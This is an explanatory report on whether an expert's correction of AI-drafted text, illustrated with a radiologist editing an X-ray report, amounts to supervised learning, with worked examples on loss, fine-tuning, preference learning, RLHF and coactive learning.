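# Expert correction of AI outputs, and whether it is supervised learning

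## Correcting an output and training a model are different acts

In expert correction of AI output, a model drafts a document, and a person qualified in the subject reads it, corrects the errors and takes responsibility for the result. Supervised learning is a method for building or changing a model, using examples that pair an input with the desired output. People easily confuse the two because a person may supply the right answer in both, and because the same term can describe both. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, applies "human-in-the-loop" to systems in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. That description fits both a lawyer repairing a clause in a machine-written contract and a student labelling photographs for a training set.

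### One word in one report

In an invented case, a hospital runs a model that drafts findings from chest X-rays. For one patient the model produces "small left pleural effusion", meaning a little fluid between the left lung and the chest wall. The radiologist looks at the film, judges that there is more fluid, changes "small" to "moderate" and signs the report, which goes to the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

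The draft is the model's text before anyone has reviewed it. The correction is the text as the radiologist leaves it, even if she accepts the draft unchanged, since accepting it is also a judgement about what the report should contain.

She changed a document. The model is a large file of numbers on a server, and those numbers stay the same when she signs. Given the same film, it will produce "small" again, barring randomness in how it generates text. It will probably make the same mistake next week for another patient with a similar-looking effusion, and whoever is on duty will have to catch it.

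Some hospitals already work roughly this way. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,980 X-ray readings at a 12-hospital academic health system where radiologists could open a machine-written draft in their usual reporting software and edit it. Radiologists made a median of 0.31 word changes (substitutions, additions and deletions) per word generated for chest X-rays, and 0.63 for other X-rays. These figures include rewording for style, so they are not error rates, but they show that radiologists did more than accept the drafts unchanged. Documentation took an average of 159.8 seconds with drafts, compared with 189.2 seconds before, though the study did not randomise who got drafts.

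Huang and colleagues compare the work to a senior radiologist editing a trainee's report. The comparison describes the task well, but it doesn't hold after the edit. A trainee who gets a report back with "moderate" in it may remember the next time, while a model with fixed weights retains nothing from the edit. The hospital's server logged every draft and final report. That log could become training data, but storing it doesn't change the model.

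The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software meant for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, describes an algorithm as "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. For algorithms that do change, the paper separates "learning", for instance from new cases added to the training database, from the "update", when the new version goes into use. A radiologist's edit in January could improve the drafts she sees in June, but only if somebody trains the model on it and installs the new version. When the FDA first finalised guidance on planned changes of this kind, in December 2024, the trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. A later edition,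 *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers what manufacturers should submit to plan such changes in advance.

In machine learning, fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. People sometimes say that the radiologist is "fine-tuning the output", using the word in its ordinary sense of making a small adjustment. This loose use is risky in a contract or a safety document, where a reader may take it as a promise that the model improves.

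A model's output can improve without fine-tuning. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when the researchers put worked examples into the prompt, without changing the model's weights. A hospital could likewise paste last month's corrections into its model's instructions and perhaps get better drafts from the same model.

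### Weights, loss and training

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare a model's weights to knobs that determine a machine's output for a given input. The model in Huang and colleagues' hospital study had about 86 million weights in the part that processes images and 125 million in the part that writes text. That is too many to set by hand, so training sets them automatically. The procedure can be explained with a single knob.

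Suppose a toy model estimates the volume of an effusion, in hundreds of millilitres, by multiplying the height of the fluid line in centimetres by a single weight $w$, which starts at 2. For a film with a fluid line at 2 cm, the model gives 4, or 400 ml. The radiologist's figure is 6, or 600 ml.

Training needs a measure of how bad that is. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse, and a common choice is the squared difference between the wanted output and the actual one, here $(6-4)^2 = 4$. Next comes the slope of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a slightly larger $w$. In this case the slope is $-2 \times 2 \times (6-4) = -8$, so a larger $w$ would reduce the loss. The training program moves $w$ a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.05,

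$$w_{\text{new}} = 2 - 0.05 \times (-8) = 2.4$$

and the model now gives 4.8 for the same film, with a loss of 1.44. Further steps bring $w$ close to 3 and the loss close to zero. This is gradient descent, and large models use versions of it on all their weights together.

If the radiologist had instead crossed out 400 and written 600, the report would be right and $w$ would still be 2. The training step changed the model's answer for every other film as well. For a patient with a fluid line at 1 cm, the model used to estimate 200 ml and now estimates 240, whether or not 200 was correct. Training on one correction can therefore repair many similar outputs, but it can also spoil some that were fine.

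People choose the loss, and in doing so they decide which mistakes matter. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire should then count 1,500 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the ratio would be higher for a more expensive house. Missing a large effusion is likewise more serious than overcalling a trace of fluid, but it is much harder to assign numbers to these mistakes, and harder still to choose a loss for a whole paragraph of corrected text.

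### What supervised learning is

With these pieces the definition is short. There is a training set of $n$ pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. Each $x$ is an input, such as a film, and each $y$ is its target (or label), the output that the algorithm should learn to produce for it. There is a model $f_w$ whose behaviour depends on its weights $w$, and there is a loss $L$. Supervised learning is the choice of weights that make the average loss over the pairs as small as possible:

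$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_w(x_i)\big)$$

Supervised learning is called "supervised" because every input comes with a target. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, introduce the subject with a physics problem, telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector, where a simulator supplies the labels. Whether a person is involved therefore does not determine whether a process is supervised learning.

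The targets don't have to be true either. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich explicitly allow for a noisy source of targets, such as a human judge who sometimes makes mistakes. If the effusion was small and the radiologist wrongly wrote "moderate", then "moderate" is still the target, and the algorithm will fit the model to it as readily as to a correct one.

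Low average loss on the training pairs is only a means. The aim is low loss on inputs the model has not met, which in symbols is the expected loss

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p}\big[L(y, f_w(x))\big]$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which films and their right readings come. Nobody knows $p$, so nobody can compute $R$ directly, and the average over the training set stands in for it. It can be a bad stand-in. Imagine a program that stores every training film and, for a new one, copies the label of whichever stored film looks most similar. Tested on its own training set it is perfect, because the most similar film is always the film itself. On new patients it may be poor. Developers therefore keep some pairs out of training and measure the loss on those. Seldin adds a warning that practitioners often forget: once a developer has used such a test set to choose between two models, its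 verdict on the winner is biased, whatever name the set goes by.

All of this assumes that the new inputs resemble the old ones, and even a change in how common a condition is can make a good model inaccurate. Duarte and colleagues point out that the mix of labels in the training data acts as a built-in assumption about frequency. Suppose half the training films show an effusion, and the model gives a new film an 80% chance of showing one, or odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where only one film in twenty shows an effusion, the same evidence supports odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%, so the model's estimate would be too high there even though it fits its training data well.

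The radiologist's edit provides one thing the definition requires, a film paired with a better text. No learning takes place until someone trains a model on such pairs by minimising a loss. People disagree about whether the whole process, including the review, should then be called supervised learning.

### Routes from a person's judgement to the weights

For models that write text, the direct route is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model further to make given target outputs more probable. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes it as supervised training on annotated input-output pairs, which is the definition above applied to a model that already has useful weights. In the running example, the hospital would collect films with their signed reports and train the model towards the signed wording. SFT can take much less computation than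 the original training. OpenAI's InstructGPT began as a version of GPT-3 that had gone through SFT on answers written by hired labellers. By Türkoğlu's figures, which don't include the labellers' wages, this stage took 4.9 units of computation for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

Sometimes the record contains a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same input with a note of which is better. The radiologist's edit from "small" to "moderate" produces one with almost no extra work, because the draft and the correction describe the same film and she has shown which she prefers. *Value Drifts* (2025) represents such a record as a prompt with a winning and a losing response. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on these records, raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one while keeping the model close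 to its starting point.

Reinforcement learning works from less information than supervised learning. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely without showing the model the right output. Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with someone walking around looking for a mobile phone signal. The bars on the screen show how good the signal is at the current spot, but not where the best spot is. A radiologist who only marked each draft out of ten would be giving this kind of feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which outputs people will rank higher and use its predictions as the scores, so that nobody has to mark every draft.

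In active learning, the model selects the inputs for a person to label, usually those it is least certain about, and training continues on those labels. If a radiologist has an hour to label films, a hospital might give her the forty that the model is least certain about instead of forty chosen at random. Her labels can then serve as ordinary targets for supervised learning.

### Where a person can stand

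A person can work on such a system before training by supplying labels, and this work can be vast and go almost unnoticed. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes MAIRA-X, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports and was developed using 3.1 million imaging studies from the Mayo Clinic. Radiologists whose past reports serve as training targets in a dataset like this influence the model's drafts without reviewing them.

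A person can also review a draft before it is used, as the radiologist does in the example. She is looking at one film and one text, and can correct a mistake before it affects that patient. To do this, she needs to be able to edit the text and know something about where it came from. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) recommends that drafts stay editable until sign-off and that the software show whether a sentence comes from a measurement, an earlier report or a model.

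A person can also monitor the running system by reviewing many cases together afterwards. Huang and colleagues did some of this by counting the addenda that radiologists attached to signed reports to correct errors. They found 16 among 11,980 reports before the model was introduced and 17 among 11,980 with it. Figures like these may lead a hospital to switch off or retrain a model, but they come too late to help the patients whose reports were wrong.

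The same radiologist may do all of these jobs in one year, and the term "human-in-the-loop" doesn't distinguish between them. Even specialists define it differently. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as training an accurate model at minimum cost, though it also includes people taking over tasks that computers find hard. An edit that is never used as training data contributes little to that aim. Under Stanford's broader definition, such an edit is a central case, and it is what matters to the patient with the moderate effusion. The rest of this report covers this work between the draft and its use, including what happens to the corrections afterwards.

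## Deciding whether a correction process is supervised learning

Writers on machine learning give the same activity different names. Bertagnoli's trade article *What Is Human in the Loop (HITL) in Machine Learning?* quotes a consultant who says of people accepting or correcting a model's results, "At the basic level, that's reinforcement learning." Stryker's *What is human-in-the-loop?*, on IBM's website, puts human labelling under supervised learning and treats reinforcement learning from human feedback and active learning as separate ways of involving people. Willamette University's course notes, *Reinforcement Learning*, call reinforcement learning "a kind of supervised learning" because the learner gets some feedback from its environment. In *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, the writer says they had used "supervised" for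 learning from any concrete feedback, such as a game score, but calls that usage "probably a mistake" and switches to "reinforcement learning".

Barto and Dietterich conclude their comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning by granting that researchers do not fully agree on the distinctions, and they doubt that definitive definitions are useful. They also point out that anyone can turn a supervised problem into a reinforcement learning problem by defining the reward so that it rises as the loss falls. This makes the problem harder, and in general the conversion does not work in the other direction. A person can therefore call both methods reinforcement learning without contradiction, but a hospital that buys a drafting model learns very little from the name. It would learn more by asking what changes when a radiologist edits a report and what information the edit supplies.

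### Two senses of "supervised"

Some of the confusion comes from the everyday meaning of "supervise", which is to watch over someone's work and step in when it goes wrong. A radiologist who checks every draft is supervising in this sense. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which Stryker quotes, asks for this kind of supervision by requiring that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use.

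In machine learning, "supervised" means that the training data includes targets, and nobody has to oversee the training. For example, if a doctor drains a patient's effusion and collects 600 ml, that volume can serve as the target for the X-ray taken an hour earlier. Training a program on thousands of such pairs is supervised learning. When an expert reviews drafts from a model with fixed weights, the expert supervises the output, but this isn't supervised learning because the model doesn't learn.

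Both senses can apply at once, for instance when the hospital trains the model on reports that its radiologists have corrected. Most of the arguments are about this case. But a system described as operating "under expert supervision" might not be trained on the experts' work, and a model built using "supervised learning" might produce drafts that no expert checks.

### Four questions to ask of a correction process

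The first question is whether the corrections train anything, and if so, what. They might train the model that writes the drafts, a second model that scores them, or a small program that decides which drafts need careful review. A vendor can truthfully say that its system "learns from your edits" when only that program does, in which case the drafts themselves will not improve.

The next question is whether the reviewer supplies a target, meaning what the output should have been, or only a verdict on how good the output was. People in the field call the first instructive feedback and the second evaluative feedback. Barto writes in a 1995 chapter that evaluative feedback lacks the information about which way to change that a supervised learner gets from its error.

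In the earlier example, the toy model estimated 4 (400 ml) for a film where the right figure was 6, giving a squared loss of 4. With the target, the training program can determine that the estimate should rise. The loss alone shows only that the estimate is off by 2, so the right figure could be 6 or 2, and the program has to try another estimate to find out which. If it tries 5, a loss of 1 means the answer is 6, and a loss of 9 means it is 2. Barto and Dietterich illustrate the general point with a telephone directory. A person looking for "Adam Smith" can stop on seeing the name, but nobody can recognise the better of two alternatives without examining both. A learner that gets only verdicts must therefore produce some inferior outputs to learn that they are inferior.

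When outputs are very short, marking one wrong can give the model the same information as supplying the right answer. If a model can answer only "effusion" or "no effusion", an expert who marks its answer wrong also reveals the right one. But an expert who only marks a paragraph wrong gives almost no information about what the model should have written.

If there is a target, the question is whether training treats it as the correct answer or only as an improvement. That depends on the loss, not on whether the target is actually correct. A loss that shrinks only as the model approaches the radiologist's exact wording treats that wording as correct. If the loss shrinks whenever the model ranks her wording above the draft, it treats her wording only as better than the draft, and a third text could still be better than both.

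The final test is whether the examples depend on the learner's own behaviour. Barto and Dietterich's definition assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution. Chest X-rays satisfy this fairly well, since the model's earlier reports don't affect which conditions patients arrive with. But the wording a radiologist signs can depend on the model's draft. A radiologist who thinks an effusion is somewhere between small and moderate may sign whichever word the draft contains, which biases the targets towards the model's output.

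A correction process involves learning only if it changes the model's weights. Training only on the reviewer's verdicts is reinforcement learning or something close to it. Training is supervised learning if it fits the model to a target that the loss treats as correct. This is still true when the examples depend on the model being trained, as they do in active learning. But a good result on old examples then supports weaker conclusions, because the next model will face different ones.

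### Eight cases

In the table, a classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list, and an agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. A reward model is the model in reinforcement learning from human feedback that predicts which outputs people will prefer.

| Process | What learns? | Target or verdict? | Does training treat the target as correct? | Do the examples depend on the learner? | What to call it |
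|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the draft and send it | Nothing | A target that nobody uses | No training | Does not arise | Review |
| SFT on corrections | The drafting model | Target | Yes | The films do not; the wording partly does | Supervised learning |
| Preference pairs from edits | The drafting model or a reward model | A better text and a worse one | Only as better than the draft | Yes, the model wrote the worse text | Preference learning |
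| Accept or reject | The drafting model, if someone trains it on the verdicts | Verdict | There is no target | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
| Rank several drafts | A reward model, then the drafting model | Verdict | The order counts as correct; no text does | Yes | Supervised learning for the reward model, reinforcement learning for the drafting model |
| Keep edits in the prompt | Nothing, in the sense of changed weights | A target, shown as an example | No training | Partly, through the drafts | Prompting |
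| Correct the labels for a classifier | The classifier | Target | Yes | No, unless the classifier chooses the films | Supervised learning |
| Correct an agent step by step | The agent's model, if someone trains it | A target for each step | Yes | Yes, its actions lead to its next situation | Supervised learning inside an interactive process |

A hospital could use accept-or-reject decisions for supervised learning in form, even though the decisions themselves look like pure evaluation. It would discard the rejected drafts and run SFT on the accepted ones, making each accepted draft a target. But the model would have written every target itself, so it would become more consistent without training on any corrected mistakes.

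Keeping a reviewer's edits in the prompt can improve the next draft, just as worked examples improved GPT-3's answers. A written summary of the reviewer's preferences can also help. People often call this in-context learning, which is reasonable if "learning" means that performance improves with examples. It is not learning under the definition used here, and you can check the difference by deleting the edits from the prompt, which restores the old behaviour completely.

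The agent is the hardest row to classify. Barto and Dietterich describe a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The good driver never puts the right-hand wheels off the road, so no recording shows how to recover from that position. A program that copies the driver correctly in 99.99% of the recorded situations can still make one mistake, arrive somewhere unfamiliar and crash. They conclude that reinforcement learning can't be reduced to supervised learning, even with a perfect teacher. DAgger, an algorithm for this problem, has the expert label situations that the learner has reached. Each round of fitting is ordinary supervised learning, but the whole procedure has no fixed set of examples.

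### InstructGPT used both

People also mix up the names because one project can use several of these methods in turn. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose training recipe spread widely. About 40 contractors provided the human data, which OpenAI used in training in two forms.

The first was the set of written answers that OpenAI used for SFT, which had about 13,000 training prompts.

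The contractors also ranked outputs that models had produced. They saw between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt and put them in order, for about 33,000 prompts. Four responses contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so a single ranking yields many comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

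$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores both responses equally, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training the reward model this way is supervised learning by the definition in the first section, because the input is a prompt with two responses and the target is the labeller's choice between them.

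In the last stage, the drafting model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the drafting model to produce higher-scoring responses. This stage is reinforcement learning, although the reward model itself was trained by supervised learning.

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, but people still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the supervised loss was a poor guide to what people liked. The SFT model's loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the data, but more passes kept raising both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The researchers made 16 passes and used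 the reward model to choose the final version.

These labellers either wrote answers from scratch or ranked finished ones, and neither task is correction. The radiologist's edit resembles both because it supplies a target output and a preference pair. Misra and colleagues derive three training signals from a single edit. A hospital that "trains on corrections" could therefore be using any of these signals.

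### The dispute over training on corrections

Of the correction processes, SFT on corrections most clearly counts as supervised learning. The hospital has a signed report for each film, and the usual loss for text sums the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each successive word of the report. If the model gave "moderate" a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss, which falls to 0.51 once training has raised the probability to 0.6. The code would run the same way if the radiologist had dictated the report without seeing a draft. If training on dictated reports is supervised learning, training on corrected reports seems to be too.

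Someone can accept all of this and still object to calling the process supervised learning because of where the targets come from. A radiologist with forty films waiting fixes a word that could mislead the referring doctor but leaves a clumsy sentence alone. She may also miss something the draft omitted, because the draft gave her no reason to look for it. The report she signs therefore depends on the draft she was given, and it may differ noticeably from the one she would have written with more time.

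Barto and Dietterich's definition allows noisy labels, so I think the process can still be called supervised learning, as the usual reply holds. But I think that reply leaves the substantive objection unanswered, because the noise in their definition is random, while the errors that a draft induces are systematic.

Suppose the true volume is 600 ml for many similar films. If radiologists write 550 as often as 650, a model trained with squared loss learns to predict the average, 600, and more data brings its predictions closer to that value. If the drafts all start at 400 and the radiologists stop editing at 550, the model learns to predict 550, and training on more of these reports won't correct the error.

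Accepted drafts are harder to classify. Barto and Dietterich deny that temporal-difference algorithms are true supervised learning, although these reinforcement learning methods train on pairs that look like supervised examples, each consisting of a situation and an estimate of its value. One of their reasons is that the learner computes the estimates from its own earlier estimates, without a teacher to provide them. A draft that a radiologist signs without reading fits that description quite well, because the model supplied the target for the film.

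Training on rankings and verdicts can also be described as either supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and both descriptions are accurate if the speaker names the model. The reward model is trained with a supervised loss, as in InstructGPT. The drafting model, which is the one the hospital uses, is trained by reinforcement learning and gets only scores.

SFT on corrections is supervised learning, but calling it that guarantees less than it would if someone had made the labels independently of the model. The remaining question is what a learner can do with targets that are guaranteed only to be better than its own output.

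### Coactive learning, where a correction need only be better

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) built a theory of learning from feedback that points to a better output but not necessarily the best one. In one of their examples, a person corrects some of the text in a machine-translated wiki page. In another, a person searches the web and clicks on the second and fourth results, which suggests that those two belonged at the top but doesn't reveal the best possible order. They place such feedback in "stark contrast" to supervised learning, which they say requires the optimal output as its target.

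The process runs in rounds. In round $t$ the system receives an input $x_t$ and presents an output $y_t$. The user returns an output $\bar{y}_t$, which is usually an improvement. A utility function $U(x,y)$ measures how good an output is for the user, and the system never observes its values. Write $y_t^*$ for the best possible output. The regret of a round is the utility that the user lost because the system presented $y_t$ instead of $y_t^*$, and the aim is to make the average regret small:

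$$\mathrm{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big)$$

How fast this can shrink depends on how much the corrections improve things. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback strictly $\alpha$-informative, for some $\alpha$ above 0 and at most 1, if in every round

$$U(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big)$$

The left side is the user's improvement, and the bracket on the right is the possible improvement. Suppose the draft "small left pleural effusion" has a utility of 0.2, and the radiologist's correction, "moderate left pleural effusion", has a utility of 0.8. The best report would also mention that part of the lower lobe has collapsed, and would have a utility of 1.0. The radiologist gained 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, so her correction is $\alpha$-informative for any $\alpha$ up to 0.75.

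People sometimes improve the output less than this, or make it worse. The theory allows for such feedback by subtracting a slack $\xi_t \ge 0$ from the right side, just large enough to make the inequality hold. With enough slack, the definition covers feedback of any quality, but the slack then appears in the guarantee.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real behaviour meets the condition, using data from an existing study of 16 undergraduates who answered questions using Google. They moved every result that a student had clicked to the top of the original list and compared the new order with the old, using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks had left the list unchanged. The improvement also appeared among students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in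 reverse order. This is encouraging evidence about web search, but it may not carry over to reading X-rays, which is a harder task, or to edits, which take more effort than clicks.

### The Preference Perceptron

Their basic algorithm assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features of the input and output, $U(x,y) = w_*^\top \phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the pair and $w_*$ holds the user's true weights, which the system does not know. The algorithm, the Preference Perceptron, starts with all its own weights at zero. In each round it presents the output that scores highest under its current weights $w_t$, receives the correction and updates:

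$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$$

The algorithm adds the features of the correction to its weights and subtracts those of the draft. For the effusion, suppose the two features are how well the text fits the film and how common its wording is in old reports. The radiologist cares only about fit. Some rounds into the process, the algorithm's weights are 0.2 for fit and 1.0 for commonness. Her correction changes the features by $(0.8-0.2,\; 0.7-0.9) = (0.6,\,-0.2)$, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.8.

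| Text | Fit | Commonness | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion" (draft) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| "Moderate left pleural effusion" (correction) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| The same, with the partial collapse of the lower lobe | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.28 |

Given the same film again, the algorithm would present the text in the last row, which the radiologist never wrote. Her edit increased the weight on fit, which raised the score of the best-fitting text most. SFT on the same correction would have made the text in the middle row more probable. The two methods also differ when she accepts a draft unchanged. The correction and the draft then have the same features, so the algorithm makes no update, whereas SFT would make the accepted draft more probable.

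### The regret bound, and what weaker corrections cost

Let $R$ be the greatest length that a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ can have. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the Preference Perceptron's average regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

*Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) had already stated the same algorithm and bound. The proof is short. The algorithm always presents the output that scores highest under its current weights, so the correction can't score higher under those weights. Each update therefore adds at most $(2R)^2$ to the squared length of $w$, which is at most $4R^2T$ after $T$ rounds. Each update also raises the inner product of $w$ and $w_*$ by exactly the utility that the user's correction gained. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths,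 so the total gain is at most $2R\sqrt{T}\,\lVert w_*\rVert$. By the definition of $\alpha$, the total gain is also at least $\alpha$ times the total regret, minus the slack. Rearranging and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound.

If the corrections are strictly $\alpha$-informative, the slack is zero and only the last term remains. To guarantee an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ the process then needs

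$$T = \left(\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

rounds. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the fraction inside the bracket and so multiplies the number of rounds by four. With $R$ and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ both equal to 1 and a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, perfect corrections need 400 rounds, corrections that recover half of the possible improvement need 1,600, and corrections that recover a tenth need 40,000. Weak corrections cost time, but the regret still approaches zero. No coactive algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general, as Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove, even when every correction is the best possible output.

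The bound describes a worst case. An experiment with Yahoo search data compared simulated users at $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The bound allows ten times the regret for the weaker feedback, but the actual difference was much smaller. The simulated users often gave better feedback than the required minimum.

Slack is a worse problem than a low $\alpha$ because more rounds do not remove it. In the volume example, let the lost utility be the error in millilitres. A draft of 400 ml that the radiologist raises to 550 ml has $\alpha = 0.75$, since she closes 150 ml of the 200 ml gap. If she kept closing three quarters of the remaining gap, and each new draft started from her last figure, the drafts would soon be very close to 600 ml. But suppose she considers 550 ml good enough and signs it unchanged from then on. Each of those rounds has a slack of $0.75 \times 50 = 37.5$, the first term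 of the bound comes to $37.5 / 0.75 = 50$, and the error stays at 50 ml. In Shivaswamy and Joachims' test with noisy feedback, the regret also levelled off above zero.

Two extensions make the theory more realistic. The first requires corrections to satisfy the condition only on average, so an occasional harmful edit does no lasting damage. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) proves a bound of the same form for people who improve a robot's planned movements. The second extension lets the system save up corrections and update after every $k$ rounds, which multiplies the last term by $\sqrt{k}$. A hospital that updated after every 100 reports would need 100 times as many reports for the same guarantee. Both extensions still assume that utility is linear in known features and that the system can find the highest-scoring output. A large language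 model satisfies neither assumption, so the theory offers a way to think about corrections to the X-ray drafts but no usable estimate of how many reports are needed.

The coactive update can still be read as supervised learning. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), a paper on robotics, treats the teacher's correction as a noisy label and sets a loss of 1 whenever the learner's choice differs from it. That loss has no useful slope, so the paper replaces it with a convex loss that is never smaller, and the slope of the replacement gives exactly the coactive update. The general regret bound for this method is too loose to be useful. To get a good bound, the paper has to return to the coactive proof, which assumes that the correction is an improvement. The same update can therefore be described as supervised or coactive learning, but the useful guarantee depends on that assumption.

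### Corrections as evidence about what the expert wants

A correction can also serve as evidence about the standard that the expert applied. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, develop this idea for robots. They suppose that a person has a reward function $r$ in mind, which gives every possible behaviour a number, and that the person's feedback is a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. People choose better options more often, though not always:

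$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(c^*)\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(c)\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best option. The full version also includes a "grounding" function, which translates feedback such as a spoken sentence into robot behaviour, but a finished text doesn't need it. The learner starts with some belief about $r$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice.

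Suppose the hospital starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the radiologist. Under the first, she values describing an effusion as "moderate" 2 points more than describing it as "small". Under the second, she values the two descriptions equally. If the options are the draft and the correction and $\beta = 1$, her edit has a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 64%. For a careless reviewer with $\beta = 0.25$, the same edit raises it only to 55%.

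With two options, the formula reduces to $\sigma\big(\beta(r(c_1) - r(c_2))\big)$. At $\beta = 1$, this is the probability in InstructGPT's reward-model loss. In this case, fitting a reward model to preference pairs by supervised learning is the same calculation as inferring what people want from their choices.

What an edit reveals depends on which options the expert was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues treat an improved robot movement as a choice between two options, the original and the improvement. They treat a demonstration, in which the person shows the whole task, as a choice from everything the person could have shown, so it rules out many more reward functions. If the radiologist was choosing only between the original report and her edited one, her edit shows only that she prefers "moderate" to "small". If she was choosing from all possible reports, her edit is also evidence that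 she did not want the collapsed lobe mentioned, since she could have added it. SFT on the signed report likewise trains the model to leave the collapse out, even if she simply overlooked it.

Jeon and colleagues warn that an unobserved set of options is easy to get wrong, and that a wrong set can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. They also note that in most robotics research on physical corrections, a push changed the robot's current movement but not its estimate of the reward.

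Signing a draft unchanged is also a choice. Jeon and colleagues reason the same way about a robot's off switch, since a person who presses it could have done nothing instead. A radiologist who leaves a draft alone could have edited it, and if she considered doing so, her signature is evidence that the draft met her standard. If she never looked at the film, her signature is evidence only of haste. Both cases look the same in a log that holds only drafts and signed reports, so anyone who wants to train on accepted drafts also needs a record of how she reviewed them.

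## Designing the review and recording the correction

Before a radiologist reviews any AI-drafted reports, the hospital chooses how the review will work. It can have her approve or reject each draft, or edit the text. It can also show her the film first, or the film and the draft together. These choices affect which errors she catches, how long she takes and what anyone can learn from the record later.

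### The form of the correction

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a moderate left pleural effusion and a partly collapsed lower lobe, but the AI's draft says only "small left pleural effusion". If the radiologist can only reject the draft, her review records that it is wrong but provides no target for training. If she can mark faulty passages, she marks "small", and the record shows where the error is. A menu of sizes lets her choose "moderate" instead. Editing the text also lets her correct the size, and it produces a sentence that can go straight to the referring doctor. Writing the report from scratch takes longest, but she is more likely to mention the collapsed lobe if she isn't influenced by a draft that omits it.

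| Form | Effort | Information gained | Pull of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Least | A verdict on the whole text | Strong, since accepting takes one click |
| Choose a label | Low | The right answer, if the list contains it | Strong if the model's choice is already selected |
| Mark faulty passages | Moderate | The place of each error, but not the remedy | She can't mark a sentence that the model left out |
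| Edit the draft | High | A full target, and every change to the draft | Weaker on what she rewrites, strong on what she leaves |
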